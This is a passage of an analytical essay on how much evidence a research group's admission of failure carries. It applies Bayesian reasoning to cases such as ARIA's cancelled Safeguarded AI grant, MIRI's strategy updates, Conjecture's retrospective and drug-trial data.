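Persistence can also be sensible, and outsiders often cannot tell it from the sunk cost fallacy. Somebody who has waited a long time for a bus may be right to keep waiting, because the bus is probably closer than it was. A group that has worked on an agenda for three years has tools, code and skills that a newcomer would have to build, so its next year of work may achieve more than a newcomer's first. Early failures may also be weak evidence against research that takes years to produce results.

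Continuing an agenda for a while can also be worth the money for what it reveals, even when committing to finish it would not be. Suppose an agenda would cost £10 million to complete, would be worth £40 million if it worked, and has a 20% chance of working. A group that commits the whole sum loses £2 million on average. But if the first £1 million is enough to find out whether the idea works, a group that continues only if it does gains £5.2 million on average. The £7.2 million difference is the value of being able to stop. The group gets that value only if it would stop after a bad result, and a group that is reluctant to stop might not.

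*Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects*, by Desai and Chulkov, makes a similar distinction for business information systems, modeling rational and irrational escalation separately. In research, the best sign that escalation is rational is that the group can say what it expects to learn next and what answer would make it quit.

Persistence can also benefit the person who persists, whether or not it helps the project. *Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three experiments with 3,888 participants, in which observers trusted people who had escalated their commitment more than people who had not, and gave them 29% more money. The trust was partly deserved, since those who had escalated later returned 15% more. Umphres (2020) found that people also rated those who escalated as more competent, warm and confident, but only if there had been an earlier investment. A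 research leader who wants the trust of colleagues and donors therefore has a reason to continue even when the evidence for the agenda is poor, and funders can strengthen or weaken that reason.

### When reluctance makes a verdict more credible

In the running example, a group declares failure on 50% of dead ends and 10% of agendas that would have worked, so a declaration of failure lowers an outsider's probability that the agenda would work from 30% to 8%. Suppose reluctance to stop cuts those rates to 25% and 2%. A declaration is then stronger evidence of failure, with a likelihood ratio of 12.5 instead of 5, and lowers the probability to about 3%. Continued work raises it to only 36%, instead of 44%, because the group continues with more of the dead ends.

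Reluctance to stop may make a group less likely to declare failure both when its agenda has failed and when it is still viable. If reluctance halves both rates, the ratio between them doesn't change. But it might cut the rates to 20% and 8%, which would make the ratio only 2.5. The verdict would then lower outsiders' confidence in the agenda no lower than 15%.

| What reluctance does | Declares failure on a dead end | Declares failure on a workable agenda | Likelihood ratio | Outsider after a verdict | Outsider after continued work |
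|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (running example) | 50% | 10% | 5 | 8% | 44% |
| Makes the group demand stronger evidence | 25% | 2% | 12.5 | 3% | 36% |
| Blocks half of all verdicts | 25% | 5% | 5 | 8% | 35% |
| Makes the group dig in after bad results | 20% | 8% | 2.5 | 15% | 33% |

Reluctance to stop makes a group's verdict of failure stronger evidence only when it prevents a larger share of mistaken exits than of correct ones. This happens if the group still follows the evidence but requires more of it before stopping. For example, a group might stop once the evidence against its agenda passes some threshold. The evidence against a dead end often passes it by a wide margin, while the evidence against a good agenda tends to pass it narrowly, after a run of bad luck. Raising the threshold prevents most of the narrow cases and leaves many of the others.

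The figures of 25% and 2% are about what this account predicts. Suppose the strength of the evidence against an agenda follows a bell curve, with the same width for dead ends and good agendas, and that 50% of dead ends and 10% of good agendas meet the group's original bar for declaring failure. If the group raises the bar until only 25% of dead ends meet it, about 2.5% of good agendas will meet it.

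An inflated belief in one's own project can have the same effect. If a group stops when it thinks its chances of success are below 10%, and its past effort raises that estimate by seven percentage points, it will stop only when an unbiased colleague would put the chances below 3%. That group's verdict of failure would be strong evidence, although its earlier optimism would have been misleading.

Other kinds of reluctance have little to do with the evidence. A director may dread writing the announcement, or a team may shrink as people find other jobs, until nobody is left to announce the failure. If this happens as often with good agendas as with dead ends, the rates at which the two are declared failures fall by the same proportion, and the verdicts that do appear are as strong evidence as they would have been otherwise.

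The last row of the table would follow from Staw's original result. Dead ends produce more bad results, so if bad results make people more committed, reluctance to stop will mostly prolong the agendas that should be abandoned. This part of the escalation research has replicated worst, so the pattern is probably the least common of the three, but it may describe a leader who has staked their reputation on an agenda and has to defend it in public.

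Reluctance also can't prevent every exit, because grants end and key people leave whether or not the research is any good. If such events account for 5 percentage points of each rate in the running example, the group chooses to stop on 45% of dead ends and 5% of good agendas. Even if reluctance cuts the first figure to 20% and the second to zero, adding the forced exits back gives 25% and 5%, and the ratio is 5 again. A stubborn group's verdict carries extra weight only if the group could have carried on, so an outsider should find out whether it still had money and staff when it stopped.

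Even where reluctance strengthens a verdict, it makes little difference to an outsider who starts at 30%, because ending at 3% instead of 8% usually leads to the same decision. It matters more to an optimist who starts at 90%, who would end at 64% with a ratio of 5 and at 42% with a ratio of 12.5. That difference could decide whether they join the field. Reluctance also always keeps more dead ends going, which outsiders can't see from the verdicts that are still issued. Of seventy dead ends in a hundred agendas, more than fifty now carry on, compared with thirty-five before.

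Reluctance can also make a verdict late, and a late verdict often contains less news, because attentive outsiders may have lowered their estimates already.

### ARIA's cancelled grant

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, gives a rare first-hand account of a decision to stop. Its Safeguarded AI programme, designed by David Dalrymple (known as davidad), aims to use mathematical models and proofs to show that AI systems are safe in settings such as power grids and supply chains. The original plan had three technical areas: tools for writing and checking the proofs, machine learning research to produce AI that could use them, and applications.

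ARIA cancelled the second area. ARIA (2025) had offered a single £18 million grant, close to a third of the programme's £59 million, to an organisation that would host the entire machine learning agenda. According to the archived call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, an earlier phase had paid up to five teams for three and a half months to develop full proposals, but anyone could apply for the grant. The application deadline was 1 October 2025.

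In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple explained why the grant was never awarded. Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed the same thing. He now thought many of the abilities the grant would have paid for would soon "come online" by default, so a dedicated team was worth much less than when the programme began.

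Dalrymple had told Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not choose no winner. The chief technology officer asked what would happen if they stopped immediately. Dalrymple said that, so close to the deadline, it hadn't occurred to him that they could. He quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. Since the deadline was close, the decision probably came around the start of October, well before the interview.

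This is only a mild case of the sunk cost fallacy, if it is one at all. ARIA had spent relatively little on this area and still had the £18 million. Dalrymple had already changed his mind about the value of the grant, and he was not trying to rescue an earlier investment. A process already under way held him back, and a question from someone who wasn't running the programme was enough to end it.

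If nobody had asked, ARIA might well have read the applications and rejected them all. Outsiders would have seen a large grant with no winner and could reasonably have concluded that no good team had applied or that the research was too hard. The result would have been almost the same, but the public reason for it would have been much less clear. Reluctance to stop can therefore distort the content of a verdict as well as its timing.

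In the table's terms, this looks like the kind of reluctance that leaves the ratio unchanged, because it's easy to overlook the option of stopping whether or not the research is good. One case can't establish that, and outsiders never hear about the meetings where nobody asked the question. The account is also Dalrymple's own, on the website of an agency that likes to be seen as quick to change direction, but he had little reason to invent the detail that he had missed the obvious option.

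Dalrymple said that AI would succeed at this kind of work without ARIA's money. An outsider who trusts him should therefore become more confident that such AI is possible and less confident that it needs a public grant. Lowering one's estimate of the research to 8%, as in the running example, would be a mistake. Dalrymple's main evidence was public, so someone who had followed METR's measurements had little to learn from the decision. ARIA may have known more about the quality of the proposals, but he did not give that as a reason.

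ARIA kept the rest of the programme going. The tool builders kept their contracts, funding and objectives, and Dalrymple widened the aim of their work from controlling physical systems to checking software and hardware more generally. His leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall with a mathematical proof that it works.

ARIA later dropped a second funding round, for the application projects. It let the existing projects run to their scheduled end, considered extending a few, and shifted its main focus to cybersecurity. ARIA gave a more specific reason for this change on its *Safeguarded AI* web page, as it stood in mid-2026. The agency had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of offering powerful AI to the public than a general-purpose chatbot. That plan depended on the hypothesis that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available, and ARIA concluded that rapid progress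 had disproved it. This explanation is more useful to outsiders than the first announcement, because anyone whose plans depend on the same hypothesis can now check it.

The revised programme, set out in May 2026, has two technical areas, and the second is now called applications. Its call for Technical Area 2 proposals, open until July 2026, could easily look like a reversal of ARIA's decision to cancel the original Technical Area 2. Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple has become its technical adviser. She had worked on it since before it began and was in the conversation that ended the grant, so she was not a successor cancelling work she had inherited.

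## Money, reputation and the price of admitting failure

ARIA still had the £18 million when it cancelled its machine learning grant, whereas many research groups that declare their own agenda a failure risk next year's income and their standing. A statement that harms the speaker's own interests is called an admission against interest, and people find it more credible because few would harm themselves to say something untrue. For the same reason, some courts accept a second-hand report of a remark, which they would normally exclude, if the remark was so damaging to the speaker that they are unlikely to have invented it.

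A simple rule shows why the cost matters. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, wrote it down for managers who must decide whether to take a drug into the next round of trials, but it works for research agendas too. The managers carry on if

pX − I + b ≥ A

Here p is their estimate of the chance of success, X is the value of success, I is the cost of the next stage, and A is what they would get by stopping. The remaining term, b, is what the managers personally gain from continuing, such as keeping their jobs or skills that are useful only on this project.

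Suppose success would be worth 100, the next stage costs 10 and stopping is worth 10. Managers with no personal stake stop when they estimate the chance of success at below 20%. If they would lose 10 in salary and standing by stopping, they stop only below 10%. If donors and colleagues instead reward them for quitting, and the reward is worth 15, they stop below 35%.

When a group says its agenda has failed, an outsider learns that the group's estimate of the agenda's chance of success has fallen below the level at which it would announce failure. For someone who gave the agenda a 30% chance, learning that the group's estimate is below 10% is significant news, but learning that it is below 35% is hardly news. People with more to lose by admitting failure will probably wait until their estimate is lower, so an admission deserves extra weight only if the people who decided to make it stood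 to lose money or reputation.

### What the verdict cost MIRI

MIRI took a fairly small financial risk when it announced in 2020 that its 2017 research had largely failed. By then it had received $4.38 million that year from the foundation Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other donors. The fund had also awarded it $563,000 for future research. Together these came to just under $7 million, slightly less than the roughly $7.4 million MIRI expected to spend that year, when the pandemic had raised its costs.

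MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter. Bourgon said this was because the institute had already received strong support and its research was in transition, so it would make its case to donors when its plans were more solid. Nobody's salary seems to have depended on hiding the failure. Still, a group that wanted to protect its income could have held the fundraiser first and published the verdict in the spring.

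MIRI could probably have paid for another year of the same research, so a lack of funds does not explain why it stopped and declared the agenda a failure.

The staff who left MIRI had not made the decision, but they lost more from the verdict than Soares and Yudkowsky, who stayed. In the rule above, b includes only losses to the people who decide.

MIRI later won praise for changing course, but this is weak evidence that admitting failure helps a group's reputation, because readers were judging the new direction at least as much as the admission. When Bourgon announced in 2024 that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, readers on the Effective Altruism Forum called the decision rational and humble, and one supposed it must have been painful for people who had devoted their lives to a technical solution. But the warmest of these readers had hoped for the change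 for some time. Another, who wanted more technical work, thought it would probably do net harm.

In 2020 MIRI's leaders said their next projects were unlikely to resemble those popular elsewhere. A group seeking approval would more likely have announced that it was joining the mainstream. Any harm MIRI suffered by admitting failure adds little to the verdict's credibility, but there is also little sign that MIRI benefited. An outsider can therefore leave the likelihood ratio at 2 or 3, the estimate based on MIRI's secrecy.

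### Applause and silence

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, has supplied a lot of the money and people for alignment research. *Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations*, an anonymous post on the movement's forum, asks whether its members now admire quitting too much. The poster, who claimed only low certainty, was worried that a post announcing the closure of the Center for Effective Aid Policy had received 538 karma, the forum's count of readers' votes. From the outside, the charity seemed to be building relationships and expertise in a field where results can take years. A project with a 20% chance of an enormous success will usually look like a failure early on, so a community that praises early closures may lose the few projects that would have justified the rest.

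A commenter named Joey, who knew the charity incubator behind the closed charity well, disagreed. He thought people in the incubator's own programme still kept weak projects going for too long. Out of six new charities, he would expect the most good to come from closing the bottom two after two years and moving their staff and money to the top two. That is about double the rate at which the incubator's charities were closing. He guessed that three-quarters of founders who closed a charity went on to something most people would consider very high impact.

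Joey's guess matters more than the karma for the credibility of verdicts. Founders who expect a good job afterwards lose little by closing, so they may stop while their project still has a fair chance. The poster replied that founders and funders should reason differently, since a funder can move money to a better project while a founder may have good reason to pivot and look for other backers.

Forum votes are a poor measure of how it feels to admit failure, though, and the Loss-of-Confidence Project in psychology shows how wide the gap can be. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) reports on the project, which invited psychologists to declare that they no longer believed one of their own published findings. It accepted only statements in which the doubts came mainly from flaws in the theory, design or analysis and the author took responsibility for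 those flaws. Contributors were offered a publication.

Public comment was overwhelmingly positive, and the project's website drew about 4,700 page views. By July 2018, after about seven months, the organisers had received statements about six studies. They reopened the call after posting a draft of their paper and received seven more. One of the project's authors recalled in Social Science Space's *Research Ethics* pages that almost everybody had agreed the project was urgently needed, but barely anybody had submitted a statement.

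The researchers also anonymously surveyed 316 scientists. Of these, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, and another 14% weren't sure whether their doubts counted. The doubts were public in only 17% of the cases that respondents described. The researchers recruited through Facebook, Twitter and mailing lists, and people who answer such a survey are probably more interested in error than most scientists, so these percentages aren't reliable estimates for science as a whole.

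Respondents could give several reasons for staying silent. The most common was that they did not feel sure enough (68%), followed by thinking disclosure was unnecessary because the finding had attracted little attention (46%) and not wanting to hurt co-authors' feelings (33%). Only 24% said they worried about how others would see them, though the true figure may be higher because uncertainty is easier to admit than fear. If most silence comes from uncertainty, the people who speak up are mainly those with strong evidence against their own work, and outsiders should take them seriously.

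Rohrer and colleagues make a similar argument. Authors are probably biased in favour of their own studies, so if they have lost confidence anyway, the evidence against the finding may be particularly strong. They also know things that readers can't learn from the paper. Christopher Chabris, one of the project's organisers, disclosed that he and a colleague had analysed an experiment on sixteen chess masters in many different ways and reported the most favourable result. He added that the original claim, about the role of the brain's right hemisphere in chess skill, might still be true, though his experiment no longer gave him a reason to believe it. A group's verdict on its own agenda can likewise remove the group's evidence for an idea without providing any evidence against it.

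Giving up an agenda is usually a bigger step than disowning a paper. A psychologist who retracts one finding still has a job and other findings, while a group that gives up its agenda may have nothing else to show a funder. How much the group loses depends a great deal on what else it has. Outsiders also don't always admire a group for quitting, since observers in experiments on escalation of commitment trusted people who persisted.

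### One agenda or many

Drug companies are a good place to study how money affects the willingness to admit failure, because regulators require them all to go through the same stages of testing and the results are measurable. Phase I is a small trial, mainly of safety. Phase II is larger and also tests whether the drug works. Phase III can involve thousands of patients and cost far more. Guedj and Scharfstein followed 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded firms put into clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared mature companies, which had other drugs to fall back on, with early-stage companies, which had no product on the market and often only one or two drugs in development. They expected early-stage managers to be reluctant to abandon a drug, because the company might not survive the loss.

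| Type of firm | Moved from Phase I to Phase II within two years | Of those, moved to Phase III within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Mature | 63 of 139 (45.3%) | 22 of 63 (34.9%) |
| Early-stage, under $30 million in cash | 28 of 55 (50.9%) | 7 of 28 (25.0%) |
| Early-stage, more cash | 31 of 41 (75.6%) | 1 of 31 (3.2%) |

Together, the early-stage firms moved 61.4% of their drugs into Phase II, but only 13.6% of those into Phase III. Tumours shrank in about 6% of patients in their Phase II trials, compared with 12% in mature firms' trials. The firms with the most cash persisted most and had the worst results. Most of the early-stage firms' drugs were in an alliance with another company, but those drugs advanced at about the same rate as the others.

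The researchers found little sign that the small, early-stage firms were pursuing larger payoffs, which might have justified taking greater risks. Their drugs were no more novel by the researchers' measure, and the few that reached the market earned an average of $12.7 million in their first year, compared with $99.7 million for the mature firms' drugs.

But reluctance to stop can explain only part of the gap. A firm that lowers its bar lets through more weak drugs without losing any good ones. If the cash-rich young firms had started with drugs as good as the mature firms' and been less selective, six or seven of their 41 should have reached Phase III, but only one did. Some of the gap must come from weaker drugs, weaker trials or trouble paying for the last stage. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, an analysis of more than 3,000 drug projects from 1980 to 1994, supports the first two possibilities.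 It found that established companies were more innovative than biotech companies, even after allowing for which drugs each kind of firm chose to test. The table is decent evidence that firms with one product and plenty of money carry on too long, but it can't show how much of their later failure this explains.

Alignment groups vary in the same way. MIRI had other programmes running in 2020, including mathematical work on agency that it was pleased with, so it could drop its largest project without closing, as a mature drug company could. But Guedj and Scharfstein's mature firms have senior managers who don't care which drug succeeds, whereas Soares was giving up the research he had been most excited about. His personal stake was therefore probably larger than one would guess from MIRI's budget.

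A group with a single agenda should declare failure less often than a group with several, and each declaration should be stronger evidence, as long as the group still had money when it stopped. Alvea, a start-up that began in late 2021, is an example from outside AI. It set out to make a vaccine against the Omicron variant of COVID-19 that would keep at room temperature, and says it took a new drug from founding to a Phase I trial faster than any start-up before it. It then discontinued the vaccine, spent months looking at other strategies, decided that its prospects did not justify more years of work, and returned its remaining funds to investors. In Guedj and Scharfstein's data, cash-rich young drug firms were the least likely to stop, so Alvea's decision to return the money is strong evidence that its leaders thought its chances were poor.

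### Confessions that money shapes

Conjecture, an alignment company based in London, risked much less by admitting failure. In a retrospective on its first eight months, Conjecture (2022) reported that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on the alignment problem. The same post advertised more than nine jobs. The company was also starting to build products and thought it should have put more effort into raising money from venture capitalists.

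An outsider can learn very little from the headline admission because of the standard Conjecture used. It measured itself by whether it had produced new methods that make neural networks easier to interpret, or had slowed the growth of AI capabilities relative to safety. Hardly any alignment group could have claimed much more at the end of 2022, so a group on the right track would have had to admit nearly the same thing as one on the wrong track. If a company would say this 90% of the time when its agenda is a dead end and 80% of the time when it is workable, an outsider who gave the agenda a 30% chance of being workable should lower that to about 28%.

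Conjecture's specific admissions are stronger evidence of sincerity than a general admission of failure would be. Its main interpretability paper had proposed that polytopes, which are regions in the space of a network's internal activity, were a better basic unit than individual neurons. The company now judged this idea to have negligible practical use for now. It said that its popular essay *Simulators*, about how to think about models like GPT, had not helped more experienced researchers. It also decided not to repeat Refine, a programme for independent researchers that had failed in its aim of generating radically different research agendas. These statements lowered the value of the company's best-known work, which it would have preferred to advertise, and a group that was only pretending to be modest could have left them out.

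Money had also affected the research itself. Conjecture said it had spent a few months making its work easier for funders to understand, and that this had slowed it down. It still believed the field needed to try a broad range of approaches, but it decided to concentrate on one unifying agenda because its funds were limited. That decision was therefore not a judgement on the approaches it did not pursue.

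Coordinal Research, a start-up that wanted to automate AI safety research, closed down. Its founder, Ronak Mehta, wrote a postmortem, which is listed on the EA Forum with the date 18 May 2026. Coordinal's system would take a request such as "repeat this paper's result with one change", write and run the code, and return a report with a record for checking its work. Mehta had planned a nonprofit but turned Coordinal into a company. His page on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, shows $125,062 in donations, $85,000 of it from one donor.

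The money was not enough. More than half went on computing and contractors, and the rest would have covered two San Francisco Bay Area salaries for six months at most. After the company began, Mehta split with co-founders twice and ended up doing several people's jobs. Early in 2026 he made a last attempt to prove the idea. On a set of research engineering tasks from METR, his system's average score rose in a month from 0.547 to 1.624, where 1 matches a reference solution, at a cost of about $30,000 in computing. The app meant to let others use the system went badly, and a friend couldn't work out the interface.

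Exhausted, Mehta decided to stop unless somebody funded him. He asked Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) for $1 million for a year. It declined in April, saying he didn't have enough research experience. Another potential funder had turned him down earlier because he would not estimate the project's impact in numbers. He had thought such estimates meaningless, but now thinks this was one of the compromises he should have made, whereas Conjecture regretted bending its work towards funders.

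His verdict contains one claim about the approach itself, that companies building leading AI models produce most tools of this kind anyway, and faster than an outside group can. Anthropic's release of its coding tool, Claude Code, had made an early version of his system redundant. Dalrymple gave a similar reason for cancelling ARIA's grant, and outsiders should treat both as reasons to doubt that such tools need charitable funding. Most of the rest of the postmortem is about money, scope and working alone, problems that would have stopped a good idea as easily as a bad one.

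### Stopping for reasons unrelated to merit

Such reasons weaken a verdict by a calculable amount. Take the running example's rates of 50% for dead ends and 10% for workable agendas, and give every group an added 20% chance of stopping whatever the evidence says, because a grant falls through, a founder burns out or a leader dislikes being alone with an unfashionable approach. A group on a dead end carries on only if neither kind of reason stops it, which happens 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the time, so it stops 60% of the time. A group with a workable agenda carries on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time and stops 28% of the time. If outsiders hear only that the group has given up, then

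P(works | stopped) = (0.30 × 0.28) / (0.30 × 0.28 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.084 / 0.504 ≈ 0.17

The outsider's estimate falls from 30% to about 17%, instead of 8%. The drop is smaller mostly because the stopping rate for workable agendas has nearly tripled.

| Added chance of stopping whatever the evidence | Stops on a dead end | Stops on a workable agenda | Outsider after hearing that the group has stopped |
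|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% | 8% |
| 10% | 55% | 19% | 13% |
| 20% | 60% | 28% | 17% |
| 40% | 70% | 46% | 22% |

Continued work still raises the estimate to 44%, because the added reasons remove the same share of good and bad agendas.

An outsider who can find out why a group stopped can make a better estimate than any row of this table gives. Of a hundred agendas with the 20% figure, about fifty stop. Thirty-eight of these would have stopped on the evidence anyway, and 8% of them were workable. The other twelve or so stopped only because of bad luck, and 44% of those were workable. A group that would clearly have carried on with more money should therefore get the same estimate as a group that did carry on.

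This doesn't quite settle Coordinal's case. Mehta asked for money to continue, which puts him among the twelve, but by the time he was refused he had been losing faith for weeks and had already mentally moved on. The calculation also treats a funder's refusal as pure bad luck, when funders try to pick good projects and a refusal is usually some evidence against the approach. But the stated reason here concerned the applicant, so an outsider with a stronger research record could reasonably ignore it.

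### Exits that nobody announces

All of this applies to groups that publicly assess their own agendas. Many agendas end when a team moves to another project, a student graduates or a grant runs out, and nobody writes a post about it. Guedj and Scharfstein had the same problem with drug trials. They could find no results for a number of trials that they knew had begun, either because the firm never finished the trial or because nobody published an abstract.

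In the running example, an agenda without a verdict has a 44% chance of working, assuming all sixty-two silent groups are still working on theirs. If fourteen of their thirty-five dead-end agendas and three of their twenty-seven workable ones have quietly stopped, the agendas still in progress have a 53% chance of working and the stopped ones have an 18% chance. Checking whether a silent group has published or hired anyone on the agenda in the past year is therefore almost as useful as hearing a verdict.

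The failures that become public are also unrepresentative. Most posts on LessWrong's *Postmortems & Retrospectives* page are about things like meetups, study habits and personal experiments. Only a small share concern alignment organisations, among them Conjecture's retrospective (180 points from readers) and a 2023 account of the failed start-up AISafety.com (105 points). If alignment researchers stay silent for the reasons that scientists gave in Rohrer and colleagues' survey, the missing cases are disproportionately those where the group was unsure, the work was obscure or the truth would have hurt a colleague. Mehta showed his postmortem to both former co-founders before publishing it and left out most of what had gone wrong between them. Someone who read only published accounts would probably underestimate how often agendas end because people fell out, and overestimate how often groups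 know why they failed.

Funders can correct for some of this, because they know which grantees never asked for a renewal and which came back with a different plan. If they also asked every group at the end of its grant what it had stopped doing, and whether it would have continued with more money, they would learn about many of the agendas that groups drop without announcing it.

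## Verdicts from people who expected failure

A group can be candid, well informed and free to carry on, and still announce failure mainly because it never expected much. Its verdict combines what it believed at the start with what it has learnt since. Outsiders have their own starting beliefs, so they should adopt only what the group learnt.

Suppose a group gave its agenda a 5% chance of working and, after three years of work, gives it 1%. The odds against the agenda have risen from 19:1 to 99:1, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 5.2. That is almost the same as in the running example, so an outsider who gave the agenda a 30% chance should again end at about 8%.

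An outsider who adopted the group's 1% would be treating the three years as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 42, eight times as strong as the group's actual evidence. The part of the drop that the evidence doesn't justify comes from the group's original pessimism.

This assumes that the group weighed its results as the outsider would have. People who expect failure tend to read an ambiguous result as a bad one, so some of the 5.2 may also reflect their pessimism. If the outsider judged the same results only twice as likely to come from a dead end as from an agenda that could work, they should raise their probability of a dead end only to 18%.

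Groups rarely publish how likely they think their agenda is to succeed, so outsiders usually have to guess how far a group's estimate moved. Suppose every group gives up when its estimate falls to 10%.

| Group's starting estimate | Likelihood ratio that brings it down to 10% | Outsider who started at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.6 | 21% |
| 30% | 3.9 | 10% |
| 60% | 13.5 | 3% |

All three groups would announce the same verdict, but the former enthusiasts must have seen far more evidence to reach it than the people who had doubts from the start.

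### What MIRI believed beforehand

The best guide to what a group originally expected is what it wrote while it still hoped to succeed, since people's memories of their expectations tend to shift once they know the result. MIRI wrote two such documents about the research it began in 2017 and described as largely a failure in December 2020.

In 2018 Soares wrote that MIRI's approaches had "a shot". He told potential recruits that he and several colleagues saw a significant chance that the work would improve humanity's odds of survival. He also called it "blue sky" research and guessed that most people outside MIRI would think it was of no practical interest.

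A year later, in a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2019) quoted Soares as saying that progress had been slower than expected but steady. He felt a little less confused each week. For example, he and his colleagues would notice that order theory, the mathematics of ranking and comparison, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He was disappointed not to have more exciting results, but expected some "reasonably soon". MIRI had added eight research staff in two years and planned to hire about ten more by the end of 2021.

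MIRI's leaders were therefore hopeful about this project, even if they were pessimistic about other people's. So their 2020 verdict is more informative than MIRI's reputation for pessimism suggests.

How much more informative the verdict is depends on what probability "a shot" meant. Suppose the leaders ended up at 4%. If they started at 10%, the likelihood ratio is 2.7, and an outsider who started at 30% should drop to 14%. If they started at 40%, the ratio is 16, and the outsider should drop to 3%. Assuming they started at 10% is safer, because Soares was recruiting engineers in 2018 and MIRI was trying to raise $1 million in 2019, which gave them reason to sound optimistic. Some of the fall also came from MIRI's sense that time was short. A ratio of 2 or 3 still seems about right for judging whether the approach could work for capable people with no deadline.

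The 2019 appeal also makes the timing of the verdict puzzling. Soares had written that years often pass between sizeable results in such research. One more year without any should have moved him little, yet within twelve months he had lost hope. Bourgon hints at an explanation in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020). Many of the researchers spent the pandemic living and working together in fairly rural places, which he thought brought quicker feedback, more experiments on the most important questions, and more changes of course. The biggest change was giving up the 2017 research. So 2020 may have produced more evidence than an ordinary year. But a small group living together can also talk one another out of an idea, and outsiders can't easily tell which happened.

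The 2020 statement is a poor guide to how research directions compare. MIRI's research leaders remained "quite pessimistic" about most of the alignment proposals they had seen, and losing faith in their own work had not made them more hopeful about the alternatives. Suppose they had given their own research a 10% chance of success and a popular approach 2%, and then cut their own to 2%. A funder choosing between the two would learn that MIRI now rates them equally. That may be a reason to stop preferring MIRI's kind of research, but not to think the popular approach is better.

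### MIRI's 2024 update

In its next strategy update, published in January 2024, MIRI was pessimistic about the whole field. Bourgon, by then chief executive, wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, which MIRI expects if people lose control of AI smarter than they are.

He thought people's understanding of how to align such systems fell vastly short of what the job required. In his view, nobody, including MIRI, had made much progress, and most researchers seemed to be working on side issues or assuming away the hardest parts. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some people at MIRI more than they expected, and made it seem more plausible that developers could reach dangerous AI with few or no new ideas. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median guess was that AGI was nine years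 away. The mean was 14.6 years, and one researcher said 52.

Meanwhile MIRI had become more hopeful about politics. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and his article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI deserved the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon took part in a US Senate forum, which Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

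MIRI therefore expected to put policy and communications ahead of research, though it would still keep a research portfolio. Its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If governments weren't ready for that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, later. Bourgon wrote that these efforts seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to.

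MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) made the same comparison, saying that hope for alignment had fallen and hope for a very long halt had risen, relatively speaking. The change has lasted, and MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports that the organization's Technical Governance Team had six new papers ready for a workshop at a major machine learning conference that summer.

MIRI's 2024 update contains very little new information about any particular research agenda. Anyone could try GPT-4 or follow the public debate, and MIRI had announced the failure of its own project three years earlier. It probably knew more than most people about how policymakers received its arguments, since its chief executive met with them. An outsider who already thought alignment nearly hopeless has good reason to follow MIRI into policy work. But someone who gives an agenda a 30% chance of success and a worldwide halt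 a 2% chance could raise their estimate for a halt considerably without changing their plans.

People inside MIRI also drew different conclusions from what was probably much the same private information. In a footnote, Lisa Thiergart agreed that a push on policy could help in the short term, but thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage after that. She wanted more technical work to support safety standards, and expected more from persuading AI companies and scientists than from substantial regulation in the next one to three years. Soares and Yudkowsky thought people should find ways to enhance human intelligence before attempting any technical alignment. Since colleagues disagreed this much, MIRI's unpublished knowledge can't have settled the matter, and different starting beliefs probably explain much of the disagreement.

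Readers on the EA Forum were mostly pleased, but some doubted the method. One asked how confident MIRI was that a research organisation could make a difference in policy. Another asked why it published its main views as forum posts when it needed to convince a much broader audience. A third pointed out that specialists judge papers in peer-reviewed journals, unlike blog posts, which anyone can judge. Somebody objected that journals were too slow, and was told that MIRI had held these views for decades. Someone replying on MIRI's behalf said its staff had been discussing more traditional venues.

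The most substantial reply on LessWrong to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* challenged its pessimism. The commenter guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them thought in similar ways. A field can look hopeless when it is only stuck on the wrong concepts. Physicists in the late nineteenth century, for example, were so sure that absolute rest existed that they spent decades looking for the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light.

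A commenter who had been arguing with MIRI since 2011 recalled that MIRI was overconfident then about solving alignment quickly, and suspected that it was now overconfident about how hard the problem was. The commenter put the chance of losing most of the future's value through failed alignment at about 50%, and thought that was more than enough to justify something like a pause. So someone can agree with most of MIRI's policy without sharing its pessimism about research.

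The same commenter feared that MIRI would lose its credibility if alignment research appeared to make progress in the next few years. Someone replied that people should trust MIRI less on other topics if it turned out to be wrong about how hard alignment is, and a MIRI staff member agreed. That commitment was useful because it specified something that would count against MIRI's view.

### A standard that most methods fail

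A group can also announce failure because of how it defines success. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, looks for ways to train powerful AI models to be helpful and honest. It expects today's methods to go badly wrong once computers and datasets are large enough, so it wants methods that will keep working as models grow. Its researchers are unsatisfied with any method if they can think of a plausible way it could eventually fail.

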